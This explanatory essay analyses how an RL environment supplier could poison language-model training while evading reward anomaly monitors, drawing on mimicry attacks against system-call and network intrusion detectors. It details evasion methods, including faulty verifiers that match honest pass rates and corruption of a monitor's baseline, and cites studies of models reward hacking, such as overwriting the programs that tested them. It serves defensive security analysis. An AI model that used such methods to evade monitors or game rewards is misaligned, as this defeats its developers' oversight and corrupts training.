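# Mimicry and low-and-slow poisoning against reward anomaly detectors

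## Environments, rewards and the monitor that watches them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it on tasks ranging from mathematics problems to spreadsheets, and they buy much of the practice material from outside companies. Whoever writes the scoring rule strongly influences what the model learns, so a dishonest supplier could interfere with a model without access to the developer's own systems. This would be a form of *poisoning*, which means deliberately tampering with training material to give the model behaviour the developer does not want.

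One defence is a *reward monitor*, or reward anomaly detector, a statistical program that compares the rewards from each source of tasks with what is normal and raises an alarm when they deviate. It adds little work because training already produces the rewards. But a supplier may know about the monitor and try to evade it by imitating the reward statistics of honest material (*mimicry*), keeping the fault weak and spreading it over many places or a long time (*low-and-slow poisoning*), or gradually shifting the monitor's baseline (*baseline drift*). How well a monitor works against such a supplier depends first on how training turns a reward into a change in the model.

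### One training step

An *environment* is one or more tasks, together with the software that lets a model attempt them and scores the attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give as typical examples a code repository with a bug to fix and a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Some environments are much more elaborate. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, relaying a report in The Atlantic, describes a pillow manufacturer that the company Turing invented, with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip.

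The most important part of an environment here is the *verifier*, the program that sets the reward for each attempt. It may run software tests or compare an answer with the known correct one. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A training step begins with the model attempting the same task several times, eight times in the experiments that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, ran. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier scores each one. The training algorithm (commonly one called GRPO, for group relative policy optimisation) then converts every score into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group:

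A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each fail has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The update makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, weighting each success three times as heavily as each failure.

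If a verifier doubled every reward in the group, or added ten to each, the advantages would not change. They depend only on how far each attempt scores above or below the group mean, relative to the spread. The advantages also don't depend on why an attempt passed. If the verifier had instead accepted two other attempts of the eight, ones that cut a corner, the mean, the standard deviation and the set of advantage values would be the same, but the model would learn to cut corners. A monitor that records only totals cannot distinguish the two cases, which causes most of the difficulty with mimicry.

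### Why the pass rate decides how much a model learns

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Such a group gives the algorithm no information about which approach works better, as Barber and Denain note, and the model learns nothing from it.

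Between these extremes the *pass rate*, the share of a model's attempts at a task that the verifier accepts, fixes the strength of the lesson. Write p for the pass rate in one group. With pass-or-fail rewards the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so a pass has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a fail has −√(p/(1−p)). Averaged over the group, the size of the advantage, ignoring its sign, is

2√(p(1−p))

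This equals 1 when half the attempts pass, 0.87 when a quarter pass, 0.66 when one in eight passes, and 0 at either end.

Very hard tasks pose a further problem because most groups contain no success. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts includes at least one pass only about 15% of the time. With 64 attempts, the figure is about 73%. This fits what buyers ask for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One described a good mixture as some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, since the tasks at 0% become learnable later. Once a task reaches about 70%, the developer might replace it with a harder one.

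An environment's *learning curve* plots its pass rate or mean reward over training steps. A useful environment's curve tends to start low and climb, but curves from unpoisoned environments vary widely in where they start and how fast they rise, and a flat one may only mean that the tasks are still too hard. Normal curves also change from year to year. Jerry Wu, the chief executive of the environment company Halluminate, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the complexity of his firm's environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to stay useful. If he is even close to right, last year's curves are a poor guide to this year's, and a monitor has to keep updating its baseline, which baseline drift attacks exploit.

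### Who supplies environments, and what a supplier controls

Specialised start-ups supply part of the market. Halluminate, which builds simulated finance work, has nine employees and, by Wu's account, four of the top five closed-source American AI laboratories as paying customers. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 from investors including people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Older data companies such as Surge, Turing and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Developers also build some in-house, and one founder told Barber and Denain that this had increased substantially. Smaller developers can also use Prime Intellect's open-source hub of ready-made environments (Dataconomy,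 2025).

Total spending on environments is less clear. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing has no obvious reason to understate the market, since it is an investor in Bespoke Labs. The two figures need not conflict, because the first was a plan under discussion and the second an estimate of contracts. Figures for individual deals are firmer. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts worth six to seven figures a quarter, and mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task.

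Exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a supplier has good reason to sell the same environment to several laboratories, and a fault in it could reach several models. Suppliers are also consolidating. Mercor bought the environment makers Sepal AI, in February 2026 (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026), and Deeptune, in July. Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, claimed in Lazarus's *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026) that his company already leads the market. A monitor that judges an environment against comparable ones works less well if one supplier built most of the comparison group.

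*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides an environment into the written instruction, the runtime in which the model works, the verifier, and a specification of which files pass from the runtime to the verifier. A supplier of complete environments writes all four, but sometimes the work is divided. Before the merger, Mercor wrote tasks and scoring rubrics, while Deeptune built the simulated applications where such tasks run. Some laboratories have their own environments and ask vendors only for packages of tool calls, rubrics and reward functions, according to the newsletter writer seanzcai in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*.

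Hosting also varies. Suppliers often deliver a container, a sealed bundle of software that the developer can run on its own machines. Others run the environment themselves. AI Engineer's *Halluminate*, a company profile, mentions managed sandboxes. Hosting matters for security because a supplier that runs the verifier could change its rules during training. If the developer holds a fixed copy, the rules stay as they were on delivery, and the developer can inspect the copy and run it again later.

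The supplier does not control the training algorithm, the number of attempts per task, the length of training or the choice of other suppliers, and often does not know how a customer uses the product. One founder, asked whether laboratories were running reinforcement learning on the company's environments or using them to produce worked examples, told Barber and Denain that this "would be pretty hard to answer."

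### A simple reward monitor

For every environment, at regular intervals, a basic monitor takes in the pass rate, the spread of rewards within groups and the slope of the learning curve. It holds a *baseline* for each figure, meaning a picture of normal behaviour drawn from the environment's own history or from comparable environments (its peers). In the simplest version the baseline is just a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The monitor then computes how far the observed figure x lies from the mean, in units of the usual spread:

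z = (x − μ) / σ

It raises an alarm if z is above a threshold k or below −k.

Suppose that after 200 training steps the peers of a new environment have an average pass rate of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that the developer has set k to 3. A pass rate of 0.56 gives a z of 3.25 and triggers an alarm, while 0.50 gives a z of 2.5 and does not. Any pass rate between 0.06 and 0.54 avoids an alarm. Collecting more attempts would not narrow this wide band much, because nearly all of the 0.08 comes from real differences between honest environments. With 400 independent attempts on a fixed set of tasks, chance adds a standard deviation of at most about 0.023 to a pass rate of 0.30.

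The threshold also determines the *false-alarm rate*, the share of honest checks that set off an alarm. If honest deviations follow the bell curve, a threshold of 3 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. A developer who checks 1,000 honest environments once a day would then have about three false alarms to investigate daily. Real learning curves may well produce extreme values more often than the bell curve predicts. For any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate at a threshold of 3 is at most one in nine.

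Lowering the threshold catches more tampering but also raises more false alarms. If tampering raises an environment's pass rate by one standard deviation, or eight percentage points in the example, a monitor with k = 3 flags it only when the pass rate was already at least two standard deviations above average, which happens 2.3% of the time under a normal distribution. At k = 2 the chance of detection rises to 16%, but the same 1,000 environments produce about 46 false alarms a day. A monitor that tests each environment separately is therefore poor at detecting small shifts, even when nobody is trying to evade it.

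### The supplier as an adversary

Security researchers describe an attacker with a *threat model*, which states the attacker's aim, knowledge and access.

Researchers most often study attackers who aim to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains some trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoored model as one that acts maliciously when the trigger is present and otherwise acts exactly as the developer intended. Guo and colleagues give their attacker the same two goals. Because a backdoored model by definition behaves normally without the trigger, good performance on ordinary tasks is no evidence that a model is clean. A supplier might also want to instil something less specific, such as a general habit of taking shortcuts, which would be visible in ordinary use but hard to trace to a source.

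Boisvert and colleagues assume an attacker who knows what the model can observe and which actions the environment accepts, but has no access to the weights or the details of the training run. An environment supplier fits this description and probably knows more, because it has to deliver tasks within the range of difficulty that customers want. In practice, that means running models on the tasks and measuring pass rates before the sale. It is prudent to assume that the supplier also knows which statistics the monitor uses. A developer can more easily keep the exact threshold and the curves of other suppliers' environments secret.

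An environment supplier has different access from the attackers in both papers. Guo and colleagues' attacker adds prompts to the training data and leaves the verifier alone. Boisvert and colleagues describe one attacker who poses as a data provider and another who plants content in an environment to make a second model misbehave there. That model's recorded actions then serve as training examples. A supplier of complete environments can write both the tasks and the verifier. If it also hosts the verifier, it could be an *adaptive* attacker, changing the rewards in response to how training is going, whereas a non-adaptive attacker must set them beforehand. In both cases, the attacker could also be a single employee or an intruder with access to the company's files, since either would have the same powers as the company.

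Such an attacker can get past the monitor in two ways. *Evasion* leaves the baseline alone and keeps every measured figure inside the permitted band, so in the example the supplier would hold the pass rate between 0.06 and 0.54. *Corrupting the baseline* means changing μ or σ so that the monitor accepts a figure it would once have flagged. If tampered environments enter the peer group and move its mean from 0.30 to 0.36 and its standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.10, the z of the environment with a pass rate of 0.56 falls from 3.25 to 2.0, and the monitor no longer flags it. A supplier can evade the monitor with a single environment, but can corrupt the baseline only if its own figures feed into it through a long history or a large share of the peers, both of which a developer can restrict.

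Lazarus, Shao, and Barber and Denain describe the trade in environments but report no case of a supplier poisoning one on purpose. Their accounts deal mainly with customers, prices and product quality, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. The closest event they report is a breach at Mercor in March 2026, when hackers used a weakness in LiteLLM, an open-source library, to take an estimated four terabytes of data. Lazarus describes the theft and doesn't mention altered environments, but the breach shows that outsiders can get into a major supplier's systems.

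Both Guo and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues created their backdoors in experiments on fairly small open models. Accidental faults, however, are common. Zeng and colleagues asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and found ways to fool the verifier in 22% of them, with no malicious supplier involved. An investigator who finds a hole in a verifier will therefore usually have an innocent explanation for it, and a supplier who planted the hole can offer the same explanation.

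## Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors

The idea of evading a monitor by imitating normal behaviour comes from research on *intrusion detection systems*, programs that watch a computer or network for break-ins. Some search for signs of known attacks. Others learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, as a reward monitor does. These anomaly detectors can in principle catch new attacks, but an attacker who knows what counts as normal can try to stay within it. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) works out when this is possible, using a detector design from the University of New Mexico as its main example.

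### Forrest's detector

A program can do little lasting damage to a computer without making *system calls*, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. The Unix systems of the 1990s offered about 180 kinds of system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) noticed that a program's calls are very repetitive over short stretches, and they built a detector on this regularity. Its best-known form, a later tool named stide, records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use, then flags any later run that is missing from the record. It ignores the calls' *arguments*, which specify details such as which file to open.

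The 1996 version stored slightly less. For each call, it recorded which calls had come one place later, two places later and so on, but not whole runs. It therefore accepted some runs that never occurred in training, as long as all of their pairs had occurred there separately.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail. They put 112 varied messages through it, which produced over 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 entries in the record. Almost no new patterns appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. They estimated that the record covered about 0.00005% of the patterns possible with 180 different calls, although sendmail could never produce most of the others. Normal mail of the kinds they had recorded gave no mismatches. An attack that overflowed a buffer in sendmail gave mismatches in 1.5% to 4.2% of comparisons, and the least visible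 attack gave 0.3%, or 24 mismatches. They expected the method to miss intruders who used someone else's account and attacks that depend on split-second timing, because the program's calls would look ordinary in both cases.

The window length of six was chosen by trial and error, and Tan and Maxion (2002) later explained in *Why 6?* why it was needed. They reran the experiments and traced the number to a single attack recording. It contained an unfamiliar run of six calls in which every shorter run was familiar, so a window of five could not detect it. In general, stide misses an unfamiliar sequence that is longer than its window and made up only of familiar parts. Six was enough for the attacks in the New Mexico data but may not be enough for others.

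In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) turned the method into a working defence. Their system, pH (short for process homeostasis), is a modification of Linux that slows a program down when its system calls look abnormal. If m of a program's last 128 calls were anomalous, pH delays each new call by a time proportional to 2^m. With the setting in their experiments, one anomalous call delays each new call by 0.08 seconds, and ten delay it by about 41 seconds. pH can also stop a suspicious program from launching another. With these two responses, pH defeated three attacks that would each have given the intruder full control of the machine.

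These results came from attacks already in circulation. Nobody had adapted them to the detector.

### When a disguise exists

Wagner and Soto consider an attacker who knows the detector's algorithm, can roughly predict its record of normal behaviour, and has already taken control of a program without making a suspicious system call. Taking control this way is often feasible because a buffer overflow changes what a program does next without making any system call. The attacker can then choose each call the program makes.

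Call a sequence of system calls a *trace*. Let A be the set of traces that the detector accepts without an alarm, and let M be the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

Stated this way, the condition is close to a tautology, but it is useful because it separates the defender's problem of keeping A small from the attacker's problem of finding as many members of M as possible. It also turns a vague worry about clever attackers into a condition that a computer can often check.

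M is usually much larger than it first appears, because an attacker can pad an attack with calls that make no difference to it. Asking for the program's own identification number and ignoring the answer is one example. Even a call that normally does something becomes harmless if it fails. A request to open a file that does not exist changes nothing, but a detector that ignores the outcome of calls records it just like a successful one. Wagner and Soto found only a handful of calls that an attacker could not neutralise in some such way. Write N for the set of harmless calls, N* for any number of them in any order (including none), and m₁, m₂, …, mₙ for the calls that the attack needs. Then

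M = N* m₁ N* m₂ N* … N* mₙ N*

Padding expands M from a single trace to infinitely many traces with the same effect, so the attacker can look for one in which the padding makes every run of six familiar.

For example, suppose a computer has only three calls, a, b and c, and the detector records runs of two calls. If the program repeats a, b, c in normal use, the record contains ab, bc and ca. The attacker needs c followed by b. The trace cb would achieve this, but it is not in the record, so the detector raises an alarm. If a is harmless, however, M also contains acb, cab, caab and so on. The trace cab passes because its two runs, ca and ab, are both in the record.

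A harder attack needs c twice, and any b in between undoes it. After the first c the detector accepts only a, and after a it accepts only b, so A and M do not overlap and no padding will help. Mimicry would become possible if normal use had also included the run ac, since cac would then pass, or if the attacker found a version of b that has no effect, since cabc would then pass.

For real detectors, the same search needs a program, and one exists whenever both sets are *regular languages*. A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise while reading one symbol at a time. Forrest's detector defines a regular language because it needs to store only the last five calls to check the next one. M is also regular, because a machine can check a trace against it by storing only how many of the attack's steps have happened so far. To look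 for an overlap, the program combines the two machines into one, in which each state records both the detector's stored calls and the attack's progress. It then explores the states that the combined machine can reach without raising an alarm.

In the easier three-call example, the detector stores only the last call, which has three possibilities, and the attack has three stages (nothing done, c done, both done), so there are nine combined states. If the attacker takes over just after call b, then calling c, a and b in that order reaches the final stage without an alarm. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the detector had a few thousand states and the attack about half a dozen, and the search took less than a second. If the search finds nothing, no disguise exists for the attack as described, though the attacker may know of variants that the description leaves out.

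### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto wanted to examine several detectors, but pH was the only one whose source code they could get. They trained it for two days on hundreds of large downloads from a file server, picked a published attack on that server more or less at random, and confirmed that pH caught it. They then defined a set M containing the attack and its padded variants and ran the search.

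The search found no overlap, because nothing in the record of normal behaviour led to three of the calls that the attack used, so no padding could hide them. Wagner and Soto then replaced the attack's final aim with one that was about as harmful but didn't need those calls. The next search produced a trace with no mismatches. It contained well over a hundred calls, of which eight carried out the attack and the rest were padding. The exercise took a few hours once the software was ready.

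pH tolerates occasional mismatches, but the trace did not make use of this, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it. The same would be true of a reward monitor facing a supplier who could place every measured figure exactly at the baseline. Lowering the alarm threshold k only catches imperfect imitations.

Wagner and Soto confirmed the result by running the trace through stide, which is stricter than pH, but they did not build it into a working exploit or try it on a machine protected by pH. They tested one attack on one program under one operating system, and they had to change the attack's aim to succeed. They also did not measure how accurately an outsider could predict the record on someone else's machine. By their own account, the experiment shows that the risk exists but not how large it is.

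Later work makes it hard to doubt that mimicry is possible. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, list other implementations of mimicry against stide and two independent methods that automate it. They are much less convinced that it matters in practice. They argue that only the buffer overflow, among the attacks in the original study by Forrest and colleagues, could reasonably have been disguised this way. The other attacks misused features that the program already had, so the program's own code determined which calls it made, and the attacker could not simply insert padding where convenient.

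### Narrowing what counts as normal

Wagner and Soto's advice to designers follows from the two sets. A detector could monitor the arguments of calls as well as their names. It could also record which calls fail and with what error, which would expose much of the padding that attackers can easily add. The record of normal behaviour should be as small and precise as possible, so that fewer attacks can match it. They also asked researchers to publish an analysis of evasion with every new detector, and to release their code so that others could try to break it, as cryptographers do with ciphers.

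The main reply to mimicry, according to Inoue and Somayaji, was to add context to the record of normal behaviour, such as the place in the program from which each call came. Another reply took up the point about arguments. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a separate profile for each kind of call that a program makes, with several models of what its arguments normally look like. One of them learns the mean length μ and variance σ² of a text argument such as a file name. For an argument of length l, greater than μ, it takes the Chebyshev bound as the probability:

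p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²

If file names average 30 characters with a standard deviation of 10, a 330-character name gets a value of about 0.001. Other models examine features such as the mix of characters, and a Bayesian network (a method for combining uncertain and sometimes conflicting evidence) merges the results into one score. Padding a suspiciously long argument doesn't help an attacker, because the extra length only lowers its probability.

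Inoue and Somayaji report that an earlier detector from the same group caught Wagner and Soto's trace. The harmless calls that hid the attack from pH gave it away, because such calls tend to have very odd arguments. Mutz and colleagues state that the approach assumes an attack will show in the arguments of system calls, and that those arguments will differ substantially from normal ones. The detector will therefore miss an attack that does harm with ordinary arguments. The profiles make A smaller, because the detector no longer accepts many padded traces, but A may still overlap with M.

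A more precise record of normal behaviour can also raise more false alarms. *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) compares recording whole runs of system calls with recording pairs, using 12 days of calls from an internet name server. With a window of six, the record of whole runs accepted 958 different sequences and the record of pairs accepted about 9.4 million, which gives an attacker far more room to hide. But the whole-run detector raised about nine false alarms a day, against roughly one every four days for pairs. Earlier New Mexico work had found the two versions similarly good at catching real attacks with windows of six to ten, so a defender who chose whole runs would be accepting the extra alarms mainly to resist mimicry. The same paper suggests hiding from the attacker which positions in a longer window the detector checks, an early form of randomised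 detector.

Some designers avoided false alarms by deriving the set of permitted calls from the program's code instead of its observed behaviour. Inoue and Somayaji object that this accepts anything the code can do, including a backdoor its author put there. pH, by contrast, detected the use of a backdoor that had been in a remote-login program throughout training, because nobody had used it during that time. Suppliers likewise write the code for environments, so a developer who defines normal behaviour as whatever the supplied verifier permits will accept every fault the supplier built into that verifier. Inoue and Somayaji propose running several simple detectors, each with few false alarms, on different kinds of evidence and combining their outputs.

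### Blending into network traffic

Detectors that inspect network traffic are closer to a reward monitor than those that check whether a run of system calls is in a record, because many of them compare statistics, such as how often each byte value occurs in the data sent to a server. Attackers had long disguised malicious code by encoding it differently each time, which defeats a search for fixed signatures. This *polymorphism* makes copies of an attack look different from one another but does not make them look normal. In *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, Kolesnikov explored worms that model their disguise on the normal traffic around them. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues then developed the idea against anomaly detectors in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*. Their attacks, which they class as a kind of mimicry, evade detectors based on byte frequencies by matching the statistics of each disguised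 copy to the normal profile.

Matching frequencies costs the attacker space. Suppose normal traffic consists of 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and an attack of ten characters contains two a's, two b's and six c's. To bring c down to 20%, the attacker has to stretch the message to 30 characters by adding 13 a's and seven b's. In general, if the attack contains nᵢ copies of character i and the normal share of that character is fᵢ, an exact match by padding needs a length of at least

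L = max(nᵢ / fᵢ)

The attack's most unusual character, relative to normal traffic, determines how long the attack must be to blend in. If that character never occurs in normal traffic, no length is enough, and the attacker must re-encode the attack to remove it. The attack can be shorter if the detector tolerates some deviation from normal traffic.

Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, proved that producing a blending attack that optimally matches the normal profile is, in general, NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. This gives defenders only limited protection, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case and the attacker needs only a match good enough to stay under the threshold. Fogla and Lee also showed how to translate the task into two standard problems for which good software exists, and such software can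 find near-optimal matches. A defender who wants to make attacks harder will do better to measure more features than to rely on the difficulty of the search.

### What must hold for rewards

Wagner and Soto's attacker writes the trace that the monitor examines, whereas a supplier writes tasks and a verifier. The resulting learning curve also depends on the model, the training algorithm and the other material in the run. To restate the condition for rewards, let A be the set of curves that the monitor accepts, M the set of environments that teach the harmful behaviour, and C(e) the curve that results when the developer trains on environment e. Mimicry is possible if some e in M has C(e) in A. Because training involves chance, C(e) varies from run to run, so a careful supplier would want it to fall in A with high probability at every check.

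The supplier must also know the detector. Wagner and Soto thought attackers would inevitably gain this knowledge of security software installed at many sites, because copies of the code would leak. A reward monitor may run inside a single company, so at least its thresholds and baselines are more likely to stay secret. A designer can still neglect to protect such information. Every user of a machine running pH could read its profiles, and Somayaji and Forrest warned that an attacker could use them to design a less detectable attack.

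Even without access to the baseline, a supplier may be able to predict it. Wagner and Soto's attacker could study several machines of the same type and keep only the behaviour common to all of them, because a partial picture of what the detector accepts is enough. A supplier could make a roughly similar estimate from its own pass-rate measurements and from what customers say they want. It can't directly see other suppliers' curves, and those change with each new model. Forrest and colleagues hoped that separate records at each site would make it more likely that at least one site noticed an attack. Similarly, an environment sold to three developers would have to satisfy three baselines, with its curves falling in A₁, A₂ and A₃ in three different training runs. This helps the other two developers only if the one that gets an alarm tells them. A supplier that can gradually change the baseline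 has less need to predict it.

Finally, the supplier needs many equivalent ways to do harm. A monitor that records only totals resembles a detector that ignores arguments. The pass rate corresponds to the name of the call, and the content of the accepted attempts to its arguments. Since verifiers that teach different things can produce the same totals, M may well be large. Wagner and Soto also mentioned attacks that make no system calls, such as a hijacked browser that leaves out certain news headlines, and they saw little that a call-based detector could do about them. A reward monitor would also miss a fault that leaves every recorded reward figure unchanged.

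Padding may work less well against reward anomaly detectors, however. An attacker can add as many harmless system calls as the disguise requires without changing the rest of the attack. But honest tasks that a supplier adds to make an environment's statistics look normal also train the model, and may weaken the harmful behaviour or teach the opposite. The formula for M, which allows unlimited padding (N*), holds for rewards only if the harmful behaviour persists after that extra training.

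## Whether a tampered environment can match its peers' curves

A supplier who wants a learning curve that the monitor accepts can start with an honest environment, whose curve already looks normal, and alter the verifier or a few of the tasks. The risk of detection then depends on how far the alteration shifts each recorded figure. If the figures from honest environments are normally distributed and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations from the mean, a shift of two standard deviations towards the threshold triggers an alarm in 16% of checks, and a shift of three triggers one in half of them. To succeed, the supplier has to keep the shift small throughout training and still change what the model learns.

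### Equal totals, opposite rewards

For one fixed batch of answers, a shift of exactly zero is possible. Suppose an honest verifier and a faulty one score the same 1,000 answers, with these results:

| | Faulty verifier accepts | Faulty verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verifier accepts | 380 | 20 |
| Honest verifier rejects | 20 | 580 |

Each verifier accepts 400 answers and reports a pass rate of 40%, yet 40 answers get the opposite reward.

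The monitor cannot detect the difference from the pass rate, but the difference affects training because the algorithm reinforces whichever answers pass. At the same 40% pass rate, the 40 reversals could be spread at random, which would put at least one in about 28% of groups of eight, or they could fill five groups on a single topic.

The faulty verifier would not stand out for inaccuracy either, because ordinary verifiers often make more errors. If the honest one is always right, the faulty one accepts 20 of 600 wrong answers (3.3%) and rejects 20 of 400 right ones (5%). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

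Some verifiers lose further information by grading answers on a scale and then converting the grade to a pass or fail. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out that quite different distributions of grades can produce the same verdicts.

### How the match changes with accuracy

The two verifiers report the same total only because the model happened to get 40% of the answers right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse verifiers that make random errors, accepting every wrong answer with the same probability α and rejecting every right answer with the same probability β. If the model's true accuracy is a, such a verifier reports a pass rate of

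R = α + J·a, where J = 1 − α − β

In the example, α is 0.033, β is 0.05 and J is about 0.917. The reported pass rate equals the true accuracy a only when a = α/(α + β), which is 40% here. The faulty verifier's reported pass rate is 12.5% when the model gets 10% of answers right, and 76.7% when it gets 80% right.

J also affects the slope of the curve. In Rad and colleagues' equations for a single task, true accuracy at the 40% point rises J times as fast as it would under a perfect verifier. The reported pass rate rises J² times as fast, because it reflects only a fraction J of each gain in accuracy. So when the two levels agree, the faulty curve is climbing about 16% more slowly.

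A basic monitor would probably miss both differences. If the pass rates of honest peers have a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the shortfall at 80% accuracy gives a z of about −0.4. Honest environments also differ a good deal in how fast their pass rates climb. Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, to write Python. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The theory predicts the result of a particular run less exactly. Gupta and Joshi note that in the same experiments, with J at 0.3, training ended at 14.6% accuracy when most errors were false acceptances and at 16.0% when most were false rejections. Training without errors reached 20.8%.

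Random errors are of little use to a supplier who wants to change a model's behaviour in a particular way, because the model learns no consistent behaviour from them. A deliberate fault would reward particular kinds of answer, which the model can learn to produce more often.

### Whether rewarded errors become commoner

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted consistent errors in a verifier for long sums with decimals. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B, and compared the verifier's rewards with true correctness at every step. One faulty verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and true accuracy stalled. With a correct verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% in a 500-step run. The tampering would therefore have been easiest to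 detect early, when the tampered reward curve rose much too fast, because both reward curves were near the top by the end.

The error rate at the start was a poor guide to what followed. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, keeping only the part on one side of the right answer, the verifier began with fewer errors but the models ended up worse. The outcome depended partly on how common the rewarded feature was at the start. It also depended on what they call its *conditional advantage*:

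C = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y), summed over the attempts y in S

Here S is the set of attempts that have the feature, and A*(y) is the advantage that attempt y would get from a perfect verifier. When a feature was common, true accuracy collapsed if C was negative and usually leveled off too early if C was positive. Rare features with a negative C faded away because correct rewards for other answers counteracted them. Such a fault would leave the learning curve looking normal, but would teach the model nothing.

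Models also learn to avoid false rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese. In the two-verifier example, both tendencies raise the reported pass rate, so the balance of 20 against 20 would not last if the model could learn the pattern behind the errors.

The faulty verifier could still take a long time to set off an alarm. Suppose the peers average 40% with a standard deviation of eight points, so that the alarm sounds above 64%, and the model's true accuracy stays at 40%. Even if the verifier no longer rejected any correct answers, it would have to accept 40% of wrong answers, up from 3.3%, to reach the threshold. If the fault also holds back real learning, the wrongly accepted answers can offset the lost accuracy. For example, when true accuracy is stuck at 40% and the verifier accepts a third of wrong answers, the environment reports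 60%, the same as an untampered environment in which the model gets 60% right.

Some errors do not spread at all. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks. Each model trained once with the tasks' original tests, which accepted some wrong programs, and once with a much larger set of tests. With the original tests, the share of reward going to wrong programs reached its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow over 400 steps, or when Zhang extended the run to 800. The original tests inflated the main model's reported reward by 8.37 percentage points, about one standard deviation in the running example. But that model's accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the larger set.

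Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them a new way to cheat. The verifier's errors were accidental, and each rewarded a particular wrong program for a particular task, so the models probably had little to generalise from. The faults in Egashira and colleagues' experiments rewarded features that almost any answer could have. This suggests a trade-off for a mimic, since the faults that teach a general habit are also the most likely to spread and disturb the curve. That reading is plausible, but it rests on two sets of small experiments, neither of which included an attacker trying to stay hidden. It also does not cover harmful behaviour that accompanies correct answers, because the verifier can reward that without making any errors.

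### Predicting another company's training run

A supplier can measure a fault's effect on the models it has, but it needs to know the effect on the model that the developer will train. The same fault can have very different effects from one run to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language model as judge in which training collapsed with five of ten random seeds. In another, the models could overwrite the program that tested them, and two of eight learned to cheat. Random errors also affect some models more than others. Qwen2.5 7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 76% without errors, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped. If three developers independently trained on a fault that had an even chance of running out of control in each run, it would stay under control in all three runs only one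 time in eight.

Stand-in models can reduce the uncertainty. Guo and colleagues prepared their poisoned prompts with models from the Llama 3 family, and the backdoor also worked in Qwen and Mistral models. But they only had to predict whether the harmful behaviour would transfer, which is easier than predicting the shape of a curve. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from an untrained model, and these predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This method helps the developer more than a supplier, because the developer has the model first.

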